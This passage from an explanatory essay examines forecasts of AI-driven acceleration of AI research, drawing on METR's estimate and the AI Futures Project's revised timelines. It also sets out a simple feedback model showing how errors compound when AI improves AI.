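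METR also lists reasons a forecast could be too low. Some growth rates had risen again recently, AECI has sometimes lagged behind AI's practical effects, and further automation could speed up progress. METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, data or compute would stop progress within the next 12 months. But its understanding of these limits changed several times as it learned new details, and it has little confidence in that assessment.

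### A forecast revised in three months

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts within days. Lifland and colleagues took METR's estimates and calculated how much faster AI progress was because of AI alone. They got a factor of 1.7. One way to reach about the same number is to divide the doubling on a logarithmic scale and give AI 80% of it:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

In August, the group had published probability distributions for this factor. Even the most aggressive, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that the factor would reach 1.7 by November.

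Their main forecast is for a superhuman AI researcher, which roughly means AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give up AI and keep the world's best human researchers. In August, Kokotajlo gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. In November, all the authors forecast that it would probably happen during 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The authors are urging such a slowdown, so anyone who scores the forecasts later will first have to check whether companies or governments chose to slow down.

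They used several methods, and the table gives the dates from five of them. Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments are worth running.

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend workers' own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
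| Extend the trend in how much each ECI point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Use the group's full model, keeping only simulated futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The dates agree fairly closely, but they are far from independent. Several methods start from Anthropic's data or from METR's reading of it, so a mistake there would shift their dates together. The full model gives the earliest date partly because it includes further speed-ups from automation. Its date moved later when the group also required AI's contribution to have been only 1.2 in May 2026, because that implies a slower build-up than in most simulated futures that reach 1.7 by November.

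Discarding simulated futures that don't match the evidence is a standard way to update a forecast, but it works badly when hardly any of them match. Fewer than 4% of Kokotajlo's simulated futures reached 1.7 in time, so the new date depends on the most extreme simulations from a model that had just failed to predict the present. The group looked for reasons why its model was wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

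The revision also depends on how reliable METR's number is. If the true acceleration is 1.3, the low end of METR's range, and AI is responsible for 80% of it, AI's contribution is about 1.2. At the high end of 3, the same share gives about 2.4. If the acceleration is 2 and AI is responsible for only half of it, AI's contribution is 1.4. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026, so the low end would hardly have surprised him.

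Suppose a forecaster starts with a 4% chance that AI's contribution is at least 1.7. A report like METR's would raise this to 50% if it were 24 times as likely to appear when the contribution is that large as when it is smaller. If the report were five times as likely, the chance would rise to about 17%. Lifland and colleagues say that many factors influenced them, and that METR's report was the largest. Someone who started with the same view but had less trust in a heavily redacted report could reasonably change their forecast much less.

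The August forecast may have been poor mainly because the forecasters lacked information that Anthropic had kept private. That month, Anthropic privately estimated the figure at nearly two, while the forecasters gave less than a 4% chance to even a slightly smaller figure by November.

### How feedback makes errors compound

Once AI helps to improve AI, a forecaster can no longer treat the pace of progress as separate from the level of ability. Better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI sooner. Suppose one unit of progress from other sources makes AI good enough to produce f further units. Those lead to f² more, then f³, and the total is

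1 + f + f² + f³ + … = 1/(1 − f)

If f is 0.41, the total is about 1.7, the speed-up that Lifland and colleagues infer. If f is 0.5, the pace settles at double. If f reaches 1, the sum has no limit, because each round of improvement produces another at least as large. Progress can then continue without any further human contribution.

A September 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues found that the feedback was not yet self-sustaining, which in this formula would mean an f below 1. That is compatible with METR's result, because AI can make research at one company much faster without starting a runaway process. A doubling of research speed is therefore not evidence that f has passed 1.

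But errors in f matter more when f is high and AI does most of the research. If a forecaster puts f at 0.4 and it is really 0.5, the pace is 2 times the old one instead of the predicted 1.7. If the forecaster puts f at 0.8 and it is really 0.9, the pace is 10 times the old one instead of the predicted 5.

The feedback may also strengthen as AI improves, because AI can take over more kinds of research work. Or it may weaken, because good ideas get harder to find or because researchers run short of compute for experiments, which is the main limit in Whitfill and colleagues' model. The table starts from METR's estimate of twice the old pace. It measures progress in years at the old pace, and shows how much follows if each such year of progress makes later research faster or slower by a small, invented percentage.

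| Effect of each year's worth of progress on the pace | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% slower | 1.8 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| No change | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 10% faster | 2.2 | 5.0 | 8.9 |
| 20% faster | 2.5 | 7.2 | No finite value |

In the last row, the pace becomes infinite after two years and nine months. Experiments and training runs take time, so the assumption must fail before then. The first column is more worrying for forecasters, because another year of equally noisy data might not show which row applies. The totals after one year range only from 1.8 to 2.5, well inside METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the present pace, yet the rows give very different forecasts for the third year.

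Ordinary extrapolation errors grow steadily the further ahead one forecasts, as in Farmer and Lafond's formula. But if AI progress speeds up AI research, a forecaster who underestimates this year's progress also underestimates how fast next year's research will go.

Naam's data on OpenAI is the best public reason to doubt that the feedback is strengthening quickly. If AI were rapidly taking over research, one would expect it to reliably complete much longer research tasks, but at OpenAI the length of the tasks it completed reliably grew only slowly from June to October 2026. METR was studying Anthropic during most of those months.

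OpenAI and Anthropic may differ. AI could also speed up research without being able to do long tasks alone. Anthropic's staff told METR that the acceleration came mainly from AI assisting people, with only some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. A researcher who gives AI twenty short tasks a day and checks each result could work much faster even if the length of task that AI can complete barely changed.

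That explanation is a better defense of METR's estimate of the current pace than of the forecasts for 2027. A superhuman AI researcher would have to replace human researchers entirely, including in choosing what to study and noticing when a result is wrong. If the length of real research tasks that AI can do reliably keeps growing as slowly as Naam found, AI could go on speeding up researchers' work for years before it could do that work alone.
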